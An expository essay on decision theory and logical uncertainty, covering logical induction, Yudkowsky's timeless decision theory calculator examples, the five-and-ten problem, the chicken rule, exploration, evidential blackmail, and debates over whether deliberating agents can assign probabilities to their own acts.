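*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it. For example, the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. She has to look at the coin to find out how it landed, but she can work out the digit just by thinking. Her uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, which *Embedded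 Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs.

Probability theory rules out this uncertainty because it requires that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and let B be the claim that it is. B is then a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". P(B) must therefore be at least the probability that 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1. A reasoner who obeys this rule must be certain of every mathematical truth, however hard it is to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

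No computer program could meet this standard. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show that no formula of arithmetic can even define a probability function of the usual kind that gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. Their proof relies on Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences. If a formula defined the probabilities, "has probability 1" would pick out exactly those sentences. Arithmetic can define everything a program can compute, so no program can compute these probabilities. They also examine a weaker standard, based on which sentences are provable instead of which are true. Arithmetic can define probabilities that meet it, but programs still cannot compute them.

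These theorems concern all the sentences of arithmetic at once. They do not show that anyone must be unsure about a particular calculation that finishes, because carrying it out removes the uncertainty. An agent cannot know her own output in advance for a simpler reason. Carrying out the calculation is deliberating, so a rule that requires her to know the result first requires her to have decided before she starts. The objection still applies to an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power, but not to one who has to work things out.

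Eells would have struggled to use logical omniscience to defend his view of Newcomb's problem. A standard argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets certain to lose her money overall. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Eells himself noted that this sets an implausibly high standard, because a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring report wide agreement that logical omniscience is a problem for any theory of limited reasoners, but they add that some attempts to avoid it only replace it with another logical idealisation.

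### Two calculators

In the 2009 LessWrong post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argued that logical uncertainty has to appear in an agent's causal graph. In his example, two calculators from the same factory on Earth are sent to Mars and Venus, where both will compute 123 × 456. An observer examined them completely before they left, but she has not done the multiplication. If she learns that the Venus calculator shows 56,088, she can conclude that the Mars calculator shows the same number.

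Distant objects are often correlated, but usually for a different reason. Suppose somebody puts copies of a letter in two envelopes and sends one to Mars and one to Venus. Reading one copy reveals the contents of the other, because the original letter is a common cause of both. But someone who has already read the original learns nothing new about the Mars copy by opening the Venus envelope, because the original screens off each copy from the other.

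Under the path rules for causal graphs, an observer can learn nothing about one variable from another if neither affects the other and the observer knows all their common causes but none of their common effects. In an ordinary causal graph, the calculators' only common cause is the factory, and the observer has inspected everything about them that the factory determined. The graph therefore wrongly implies that she can learn nothing about the Mars display from the Venus display.

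In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky assigns probabilities in a similar case, where calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune both multiply 678 by 987. A trustworthy source says that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and the observer considers these equally likely.

| Displays | Probability if independent | Probability she should assign |
|---|---|---|
| Both show 669,186 | 25% | 50% |
| Both show 669,168 | 25% | 50% |
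| They differ | 50% | 0% |

She would bet badly if she treated the two results as independent. She would pay up to $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 *and* Neptune shows 669,168, even though that ticket can never pay. She would also refuse to pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 *or* Neptune shows 669,168. That ticket is certain to pay, so buying it guarantees a 10-cent profit, but she would give it only a 75% chance of winning and value it at about $1.58.

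Some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed number, so giving it a probability makes no sense. Yudkowsky replies that a die roll written down inside a sealed envelope is fixed too, and that in both cases people have to act without knowing the number. Suppose someone must choose between a gamble that kills her if the product is 669,186 and one that kills her unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. If she hasn't done the multiplication, she should choose the gamble on the product, because as far as she can tell it has a one-in-two chance of killing her, while the coin gamble has a fifteen-in-sixteen chance. Her choice is reasonable even though the product is in fact 669,186.

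### A node for the abstract result

Yudkowsky solves this by adding a node for the result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. The observer can learn this result only through something that computes it, such as a calculator, a brain or a sheet of working. When she sees 56,088 on the Venus display, she updates her belief about the result, and through it her belief about the Mars display. Once she knows the result, however she learned it, the displays are independent again, because any remaining doubt about them concerns separate physical faults.

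Another 2009 post by Yudkowsky, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, adds unreliable calculators. Two show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, and an observer would naturally treat all three displays as evidence about a single result. Suppose she starts out thinking the two numbers equally likely, and each calculator independently has a 90% chance of showing the right one and a 10% chance of showing the other. The probability that the result is 56,088 becomes

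(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.9.

She should then expect a fourth calculator to show 56,088 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A doctor would use the same method to combine three imperfect tests for one disease.

A graph can also record a correlation between two variables without explaining it, usually with a dashed line. Such a line could represent the correlation between the calculators, but it would not show that doing the multiplication removes that correlation. Learning the product in any other way also removes it, which is the best reason to think that the missing common factor is the product itself and not a physical link that the observer overlooked.

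### An agent and a copy of its code

An agent and a predictor can be related in the same way as the two calculators. Suppose the agent has read her own source code and knows that the predictor will run a copy of it and fill the opaque box if the output is "one box". She has observed every physical common cause of her act and the prediction, but still expects them to match. Yudkowsky concludes that her graph needs a node for the output of her decision procedure, just as the calculators' graph needs one for the product.

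Yudkowsky illustrates this with Andy, a mind running on a computer, who meets the predictor at 7 a.m. and chooses at 8 a.m. In between, the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings and runs the copy to see what it chooses. An observer could know Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. and still learn about his choice from the copy's choice, as long as she hasn't worked out what that state leads to. If she assigns a 60% probability to Andy's procedure returning "one box", she should assign the same probability to the opaque box being full. If she then sees Andy take one box, she can be practically certain that the opaque box is full. Andy can use the same graph and probabilities to guess at his own choice.

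Yudkowsky contrasts Andy with Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games and can reliably tell from a player's choice what the opaque box contains. When Bob's own turn comes, he calculates as if his choice were unrelated to the box's contents. He therefore considers a world in which two faithful runs of the same computation give different results, which he can see is impossible.

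A follower of CDT can answer that Bob needn't be wrong about any probability. Bob can agree that taking one box would be a sign that the box is full, and still hold that only the effects of a choice are reasons for making it. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that using such a graph to describe one's uncertainty does not commit anyone to TDT.

The argument is easiest to make for an exact copy. A predictor could also use a different program that reaches the answer by a shortcut, as the young Gauss is said to have summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. Whether such a program shares the agent's output node is a further question.

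### What the argument leaves open

The calculators show that an output can provide evidence to someone who hasn't worked it out, even if she knows every physical fact that will produce it. This is enough to answer the charge that EDT is circular. An agent who is still deliberating can condition on each act in turn, using her current beliefs about her procedure rather than its actual output. But EDT's advice then depends on how much she has calculated, since a little more thought could change her probabilities.

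Uncertainty about a procedure's output does not imply that the output causes anything. Suppose someone finds two identical machines, each with an unmarked button. She can learn what one button does by pressing the other. A graph of her uncertainty needs a node for "what this button does", even though this is a fact about how the machines work, not an event that acts on them. Yudkowsky calls uncertainty about computations "causelike" because it obeys the rules for dependence and screening off, without claiming that computations exist as abstract objects. A logically omniscient observer would not need the node, since she could work out what each machine would do from its state. Treating the node as something to intervene on, as in timeless decision theory (TDT), requires a separate argument.

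The argument also doesn't explain how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts. For now, Yudkowsky suggests asking a human mathematician. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also concedes that the theory doesn't fully explain how to draw the graphs, for instance when one computation reasons about another without running it. Proofs are especially hard to graph. In a causal chain from A to B to C to D, someone who knows that A happened can usually still learn about D by observing C. But if A, B, C and D are statements and each implies the next, knowing that A is true already establishes D.

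### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues devised an algorithm that supplies such probabilities. It assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about what a given program returns on a given input, and revises them daily as a slow process produces theorems. Each probability is a price in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Traders look for mistakes in the prices and bet against them. The prices count as a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The definition considers only traders whose strategies a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning roughly that the work grows at a manageable rate.

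Suppose a program is known to return either "one box" or "two boxes", and shares in the two outputs cost 40 and 30 cents. A trader who buys both pays 70 cents and is sure to get $1 back, without knowing which output is right. If such prices persisted, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually correct them. For the same reason, it can't forever give different prices to the outputs of two calculators that do the same sum. And if traders can find no pattern in the later digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies the method to an agent that faces an unfamiliar program and can put a price on "the opponent cooperates" before it has a proof either way.

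The guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't show that the prices will be any good by the time an agent has to choose. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as "abysmal". It also can't focus its computation on the question that matters for a particular decision.

The most serious gap for decision theory concerns outputs that the procedure does not return. An agent who will take two boxes needs to know how probable a full box is given that her procedure returns "one box". That condition is logically false, although she may not know it yet. Mathematicians often reason sensibly about false suppositions. In 1993, they could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a certain unusual kind. Once the theorem was proved, standard logic allowed anything to follow from its being false. Garrabrant and colleagues think a logical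 inductor probably has reasonable beliefs about what would follow from a false statement that nobody has yet refuted, but they cannot guarantee this.

Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same difficulty for FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, and asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. Such agents could exist, so this supposition is not a logical falsehood, and if she is unsure what kind of agent she is, she can condition on it. An agent who has read her own code does not have this uncertainty. For her, the proposal has the same problem as imagining a different procedure, because the predictor's copy would have to change too.

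## Can a procedure leave its own output out of its calculation?

While deliberating, an agent can suppose that its procedure returns one act, work out what would follow, and then do the same for the other acts. The results depend on which other facts it uses. It may know that its procedure returns whichever act is best, and using that fact causes problems.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* discusses an example from Gary Drescher. An agent can choose among acts A1, A2, A3 and so on, and each act is worth its number. It considers A7 first and finds that it is worth 7. Then it considers A6, which is worth 6, but reasons that if it chooses A6, then A6 must be worth at least 7, because the agent always maximises value and already knows of an act worth 7.

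The inference is valid. The agent believes that A7 is worth 7, that A6 is worth 6 and that its procedure returns the best act. It now also supposes that its procedure returns A6, and these four claims cannot all be true. An observer who didn't know the values could sensibly use the same inference, because a well-informed friend's choice of A6 over A7 is a good sign that A6 is better. But the inference doesn't help an agent that is still choosing, because every act looks at least as good as A7 once the agent supposes that it will choose that act. The agent has to set one of its beliefs aside while it makes the supposition. Drescher concluded more generally that a "what if" question has no definite answer until someone specifies what to hold fixed.

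### The five-and-ten problem

Contradictions like this cause more serious problems when an agent reasons by formal proof. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, cares only about money, and has the complete code for itself and its surroundings. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent will in fact take the $5, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if it takes the $10, it gets a million dollars."

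Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives a simple example of how this can mislead. A program looks for the best act for an agent by searching for proofs about what each act leads to, starting with the best outcome. The acts High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. The agent's whole code is "return Low". If the program considers Med before High, it finds a proof that Med leads to the outcome worth 3, because the agent provably doesn't return Med and anything follows from a falsehood, so it recommends Med.

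An agent that evaluates its own acts is in a different position, because its output depends on what its search finds. But the search can still go wrong. Consider an agent with the following procedure:

- Search for a long time for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y.
- If the search finds one, take the $5.
- Otherwise, take the $10.

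If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though this looks like a sensible way to end up with the $10. The proof uses Löb's theorem (1955), which applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. In this proof, P is the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

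1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof of it.
3. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the $5.
4. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can reproduce steps 1 to 4, so it can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

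P is true and its proof is valid, but the proof is "spurious" because the second half of P is true only because the agent acts on the proof. Experience will never correct the agent, because it never takes the $10, and a longer search only makes it more likely to find the proof. The bias towards the $5 comes from the code, which has the agent take the $5 when the search succeeds, rather than from the notes themselves. If the code swapped the two notes, the same reasoning would lead the agent to take the $10.

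Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, examines a more even-handed agent, which finds a provable payoff for each act and takes the act with the highest payoff. The derivation is similar, but two of its steps go from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find that proof". To take those steps, the agent needs to know a good deal about its search order, in particular that a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $0" would come before any proof that gave the $10 another value. If those steps were always available, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

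Checking proofs for errors doesn't protect the agent either. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and takes an act if the proof validly shows that act is best. A malicious source can then supply a proof that is valid but spurious, and the agent will act on it.

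### Cutting the output from its causes

Yudkowsky restricts what the agent may infer from a supposed output. The agent first conditions on the initial state of its computation, including its preferences and inputs. It then intervenes to set the output to each act in turn, cutting the output off from its causes. Timeless decision theory's formula for expected utility is based on this operation.

In Drescher's example, an arrow from the values of the acts to the output represents the rule "return the best act". Once the agent has cut that arrow, it can't infer anything about A6's value from supposing that it returns A6, so A6 is still worth 6 and the agent chooses A7. Cutting the arrow also removes the five-and-ten problem, because the agent sets the output to "take the $10" and traces the effects without combining this with a proof that it takes the $5.

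Yudkowsky also suggests that the cut may be needed to prevent an infinite regress. To produce an output, the formula has to compare the acts. If comparing them required a model of the formula's own output, that model would have to compare the acts too, and so on without end. Cutting the arrows lets the formula take an output as given without calling itself again.

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* applies a similar argument to whole worlds. An ideal follower of EDT would construct every possible world and then condition on its act. But each world contains the agent doing the same calculation, so the process never ends without some method for picking a self-consistent answer. The worlds that a follower of CDT imagines also contain the agent, but the intervention fixes what the agent does, so the follower doesn't need to run the agent's calculation.

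Taylor makes this claim for problems without predictors. If a predictor runs a copy of the agent, the copy's answer also affects the world. Intervening on the procedure's output determines the copy's answer, because it fixes the result wherever the procedure runs, whereas intervening on the agent's physical act does not. This is an advantage of making the output the variable, provided the agent can recognise where its procedure runs.

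The regress argument, though, shows only that a calculation cannot contain a completed run of itself. An agent can meet that requirement without intervening on anything, by treating its output as uncertain, like the answer to a multiplication it hasn't done, and conditioning on each possibility. Drescher's agent cannot do this because it already knows both the values and the rule for choosing between them, so its output follows in one step. The cut is most useful to agents that, like this one, know too much about themselves to be uncertain about their output.

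Taylor points out that interventions are odd too. Suppose a deterministic agent always takes the $10. To evaluate taking the $5, it has to imagine a world in which a law of physics fails, and that failure could have important consequences besides the agent's act. If the intervention is on the procedure's output, the agent has to imagine a failure of logic instead.

### The chicken rule

There is also a remedy for agents that reason by proof and have no causal graph. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev presents an agent that he devised with Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong. The agent has access to an imaginary device that reports whether a given statement has a proof. It follows three steps:

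1. If there is a proof that it does not take some act, take that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each act a payoff that provably follows from taking it.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Slepnev describes as playing chicken with the universe. If the agent finds a proof that it does not take some act, it takes that act. The formal system would then have proved a falsehood, so if the system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, no such proof exists. The agent therefore never has to use the rule, and it cannot find a spurious proof that depends on such a proof.

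Slepnev shows that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs the agent's code. The system can prove from the problem description alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking two yields $1,000. Suppose it could also prove that taking one box yields $42. Since the payoff cannot be both $42 and $1,000,000, the system could prove that the agent does not take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, so the system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, this cannot happen, and the agent finds only the correct payoffs.

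For simple agents that know their own search order, Benson-Tilsen proves that something equivalent to the chicken rule is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result. For each act, the agent must first look for a proof of the highest conceivable payoff. If it could prove that it doesn't take an act, it would assign that act the highest payoff. It would then have to choose an act it provably does not take, which is impossible if the system is sound.

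The program that wrongly recommended Med has the same protection when it evaluates itself, because it starts with the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein explain why. Suppose there is a proof that the program does not return Med. Then there is also a proof that Med leads to the outcome worth 3, so the program stops during its first pass. It cannot return Med, so it must return another act that provably leads to that outcome. Since it does return that act, it actually gets the outcome worth 3.

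Benson-Tilsen is not entirely happy with the chicken rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

The chicken rule ensures that an agent can consistently suppose each of its acts, but it can also lead the agent to draw bad inferences from those suppositions. Suppose one act pays $10, unless the agent's formal system can prove that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays nothing. A second act pays $5. An agent that took the first act would get $10, because a sound system cannot prove that the agent doesn't take an act that it does take. But by Löb's theorem again, an agent with the chicken rule can prove that only the rule would make it take the first act. The rule applies only when there is a proof that the agent does not take the act, and the act pays nothing when there is such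 a proof. The agent therefore concludes that the first act pays nothing, and takes the $5.

### Acts with probability zero

When an agent reasons with probabilities instead of proofs, being certain of its output gives every other act probability zero, so EDT's formula divides by zero for those acts. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 could treat the $10 as worthless, take the $5, and so confirm its certainty. Christiano (2018) writes in *EDT vs CDT 2* that his earlier defence of EDT left out an important argument for CDT, which is that EDT needs to condition on the impossible.

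In another post, *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, Christiano explains how an EDT agent can ignore what determines its decision. It should condition on making the decision after receiving particular inputs, not just on making the decision. If its beliefs fit a causal diagram, conditioning then gives the same result as intervening, so the agent can delete everything upstream of the decision, including its own deliberation, which is too complicated for it to model.

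This still requires each act to have a probability above zero. One commenter objected that CDT can evaluate acts that never happen and EDT cannot. Another replied that an agent could add random noise to its acts, calculate the conditional probabilities, and then let the noise shrink to zero. The commenter thought this was safe unless the answer depended on how the agent added the noise.

The answer can depend on that. Suppose an agent that nearly always takes the $5 could end up with the $10 in two ways. With probability r, a random draw makes it take the $10, which is then worth $10. With probability d, a cosmic ray damages its circuits and makes it take the $10, and repairs cost $8, so it keeps only $2. Given that the agent takes the $10, its expected gain is

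(10r + 2d) / (r + d).

If r is 100 times d, this comes to about $9.92, and the agent prefers the $10. If d is 100 times r, it comes to about $2.08, and the agent prefers the $5. Shrinking both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change these figures.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a similar agent that takes the best act only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes that act, it would pay a significant sum to have someone reset it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even when the probabilities are defined, they may reflect what would have *caused* the agent to take an act, which can be irrelevant to what the act would achieve. They therefore don't consider undefined probabilities the main problem.

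### Occasional random exploration

An agent can make the random draw matter more than the cosmic ray by deliberately acting at random on a small fraction of occasions. This is called exploration, and it keeps the probability of every act above zero. In the five-and-ten problem, an exploring agent sometimes takes the $10, sees that this gets it $10, and prefers that act from then on. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it could then treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

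An agent that explores at random can still learn the wrong lesson when something else predicts its choices. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees the agent's deliberate choices but not its random draws. An agent that normally takes both boxes finds the opaque box empty whenever it randomly takes one, so it gets $0 instead of its usual $1,000. An agent that normally takes one box gets $1,001,000 whenever it randomly takes both. Exploration favours two-boxing in either case because the agent learns the effect of an unpredictable act, even though agents that deliberately take one box usually end up far richer. A reply to *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* raises the same difficulty for an agent that faces a copy of itself. Randomisation would work as intended only if the copies randomised together, which is unrealistic.

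Taylor proposes a way to get the benefit of exploration without exploring. An agent that is certain of taking the $5 can have self-consistent beliefs, but they are extremely unstable. As soon as it gives taking the $10 any probability, it correctly estimates what the $10 would bring. Taylor therefore requires an agent's beliefs to be the limit of a sequence of beliefs under which every act has some chance of happening. Throughout such a sequence, taking the $10 brings $10 and taking the $5 brings $5, so the agent at the limit takes the $10 every time.

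The idea resembles trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which requires a strategy to still make sense if players occasionally make mistakes. Taylor extends the method to three or more acts by dividing the choice into stages. According to a later note in the post, this sometimes fails because the agent at an early stage may expect to choose badly at a later one. Taking a limit always gives the agent a definite estimate, but the cosmic-ray example suggests that the estimate can depend on why the agent would have taken the unlikely act.

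### Fallenstein's case

*Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case in which an agent that cannot predict its own output loses a great deal of money. Fallenstein had never found the smoking lesion a convincing objection to EDT, because an artificial agent would know its own utility function and could condition on it. The new case, devised with Soares, does not depend on the agent being ignorant of its utility function.

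An agent that follows EDT has invested in a company whose chief executive may be about to resign over a scandal. It thinks the probability of a scandal is 0.4%, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher also has the agent's source code and uses it to predict, very reliably, whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain email. The researcher sends the email in only two situations:

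- There is no scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will refuse.

The email explains the whole arrangement and asks for the money, without revealing which situation holds. If the agent has received the email and pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though the payment does not prevent a scandal.

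An agent that pays when asked receives the email 99.6% of the time. Its average loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An agent that refuses loses money only if there is a scandal, so its average loss is $0.6 million. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls the case "Evidential Blackmail" and presents it as one that Eells's tickle defence does not cover.

In the comments on Fallenstein's post, Demski tried to apply that defence anyway. If the agent can work out that it is the kind that pays, it knows that the researcher predicted payment, whatever it now does, so refusing would not be a sign of scandal. It would then refuse, which contradicts the assumption that it pays. Demski found this reasoning implausible, because an agent that supposes it will refuse will probably also suppose that the researcher foresaw the refusal.

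Demski then considered an agent that follows the chicken rule and otherwise takes the act with the highest conditional expected utility. It cannot predict that it will pay, because it cannot tell whether the chicken rule will make it do something else. But it knows that the researcher's prediction is correct, so its act still carries information about the scandal, and it pays. Demski concluded that the tickle defence fails *because of* the chicken rule.

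In the causal graph, the scandal and the output are unrelated until the agent reads the email. The email depends on both the scandal and the prediction, and the prediction depends on the output, so reading the email opens a path from the output to the scandal. Knowing the output would block this path, but the chicken rule prevents the agent from knowing it.

An agent that intervenes on its output refuses to pay. Suppose it starts out thinking that it is equally likely to pay or refuse. The email is then equally likely to arrive whether or not there is a scandal, so the probability of a scandal stays at 0.4% after the agent reads it. Setting the output to "refuse" does not change that probability, because the scandal does not depend on the output. On average, refusing costs $0.6 million and paying costs $100.6 million.

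Exploration also leads to refusal if the researcher cannot foresee the random draws. An agent that normally pays will occasionally refuse at random and find that there is no scandal and that it has kept its $100 million. But unforeseen exploration also favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the chicken rule led to one-boxing. The remedy chosen for undefined probabilities can therefore determine whether the agent behaves as EDT or CDT recommends, even if its designer only wanted to avoid dividing by zero.

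Demski added that an agent that knew about the scheme in advance would try to block the researcher's emails, so it isn't glad to pay for good news. Fallenstein compared this with a CDT agent about to face Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor makes its prediction, the agent would gladly pay for a potion that left it unable to lift more than one box. In both cases, the agent would pay or make an effort beforehand to avoid a choice that its theory would later recommend.

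### What the agent can safely ignore

A procedure can't use its finished output in the calculation that produces it, because it would need the answer before it could start. It also must not infer that an act is good from the supposition that it returns that act. The agent can still suppose each output and use what it knows about its preferences and inputs.

The agent may also ignore everything else that determines its output, as long as it has already accounted for its initial state. In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky has the agent condition on its liking for smoking, as in the tickle defence. The agent then loses no information by cutting the arrow into its output, and an agent that follows EDT can make the same cut to save effort.

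The same cut can lead to a worse decision if the agent does not know its initial state. In the example with the craving, half the population had the lesion, but 87.5% of those who felt the craving had it. Suppose a treatment costing 60 would prevent the cancer, which is worth −100. An agent that uses the 50% figure would expect the treatment to save 50 and would decline it. An agent that knows about its craving would expect the treatment to save 87.5 and would accept it. If the agent cannot observe the craving, its inclination to smoke may be its only evidence of the craving, and the cut discards that evidence. A comment on *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist* makes this point about Christiano's shortcut, which ignores whatever influences the agent through its inputs, even when the agent cannot observe all of them. Yudkowsky says that an agent unable to observe its own utility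 function falls outside TDT as he formulated it.

However, knowing the initial state does not make up for ignoring what *follows* from the output. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that knows all its preferences and inputs still needs to take into account the connection between its output and the prediction. More controversially, TDT recalculates everything downstream of the output, including facts the agent has already observed.

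## Can an agent assign probabilities to its own choices while deciding?

An agent can suppose that its procedure returns "one box" without assigning that a probability. Some philosophers think an agent cannot assign probabilities to its own choices while deciding, or at least shouldn't. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. The view seems to threaten EDT, because P(S | A) is usually defined by dividing by P(A), and an agent that assigns no probability to A has no P(A).

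Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. According to the weak thesis, an agent who is choosing among several acts gives none of them a probability of zero or one. According to the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi applies both theses only to the choice she is making now, so she may still predict her later choices as she might predict someone else's. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, also argues that the principle is best read as covering acts the agent can perform now.

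Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, defended the strong thesis and rejected Jeffrey's version of EDT because it gives acts probabilities. One could object that such probabilities are incoherent, that they do not correspond to any bets the agent would accept, or that they play no useful part in choosing. The third objection is weaker than the first, because an agent could keep useless probabilities without harm but would have to abandon incoherent ones.

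### Betting on one's own act

A traditional way to measure someone's beliefs is to see what bets she will take. If she will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.7. The highest price she will pay, divided by the prize, is her betting rate. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain how Frank Ramsey built a general theory of belief on this idea in 1926. The method works for rain because buying a ticket doesn't affect whether it rains.

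A bet on the agent's own act is different because it changes what the act is worth to her. Suppose she can take the bus to work, which is worth 10 to her, or walk, which is worth 6. Someone offers her a ticket that pays out if she walks. If she buys it, walking is worth 6 plus the ticket's net gain, which is its prize minus its price.

| Ticket on walking | Price divided by prize | Value of walking with the ticket | What she does |
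|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 4, pays 6 | 0.67 | 6 + 2 = 8 | Refuses it and takes the bus |
| Costs 10, pays 15 | 0.67 | 6 + 5 = 11 | Buys it and walks |
| Costs 95, pays 100 | 0.95 | 6 + 5 = 11 | Buys it and walks |

She refuses a ticket at a rate of 0.67 but buys one at 0.95, so no single betting rate fits her behaviour. Whether she buys depends only on whether the gain exceeds 4, the difference in value between the bus and walking. Her decisions about the tickets therefore show how much she prefers the bus, not how likely she thinks she is to walk. The prices and prizes of the first two tickets come from Rabinowicz's reconstruction of Spohn's argument.

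Rabinowicz objects that buying the ticket is not the same as deciding to walk. Suppose that if she buys the second ticket, there is a 10% chance that she takes the bus anyway. Buying it is then worth 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (10 − 10) = 9.9, slightly less than the 10 she gets by ignoring the offer. The argument therefore assumes that she is certain to follow through, presumably because she is certain that she acts rationally. But if she is certain of that, and can work out which act is rational, she is already certain of what she will do. That contradicts the weak thesis, which Spohn surely did not mean to deny.

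A more careful version of the argument avoids this assumption. The offer of the ticket makes her more likely to walk, so her response to it cannot measure how likely she thought she was to walk before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts this, but concludes only that probabilities are not always betting rates. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, supports that conclusion with a case that doesn't involve choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he had bet a million dollars on it, he would probably lie awake. The bet would change the probability it was meant to measure, even though he does assign a high probability to falling asleep when there is no bet.

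Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could in principle measure the agent's probability of walking. She agrees to trade a ticket at a fixed price, and the other party then decides whether she must buy or sell it. As long as she has no idea which it will be, the commitment gives her no extra reason to walk or to take the bus. Suppose the ticket pays 100 if she walks and the price is 30. If her probability of walking is 0.3, buying and selling are both worth zero on average. If it is 0.5, buying is worth 20 and selling is worth −20. An agent who judges the commitment by the worse of these two figures will accept it only if the price matches her probability. Rabinowicz concedes that people almost always have some idea of what the other party will choose. The method also depends on the agent's rule for choosing under such uncertainty, and under Levi's own rule she would refuse the commitment.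 Still, the arrangement shows that these probabilities can be connected to betting even though ordinary bets don't reveal them.

### Certainty about choosing rationally

Levi's argument also uses bets. Suppose the agent prefers taking the bus to walking, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 100 if she takes the bus. She can buy the ticket and then take the bus, so she should be willing to pay any price up to 100. Her betting rate for taking the bus is therefore 1. If her betting rates are her probabilities, she is certain that she will take the bus. But Levi holds that an act she is certain she won't perform is not an option for her, which rules out walking. In every decision, then, only rational acts would remain as options, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

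Rabinowicz replies that the agent might be willing to both buy the ticket and take the bus without being willing to buy the ticket considered by itself. Similarly, a driver behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he is unsure whether he will swerve. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that this changes the situation. If the agent controls both the purchase and the journey, she can be sure of carrying out the combination she chooses. If she has to evaluate the ticket by itself, she is treating her journey as outside her control, so she isn't deliberating about it.

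Levi also denies that he and Spohn consider it incoherent in itself for an agent to have probabilities for her own options while deliberating. But these probabilities would be a "useless epiphenomenon", because she could not use them to calculate expected values. The argument about rational choice shows a conflict only if she does use them to calculate expected values and the principles of choice are supposed to rule out some of her options.

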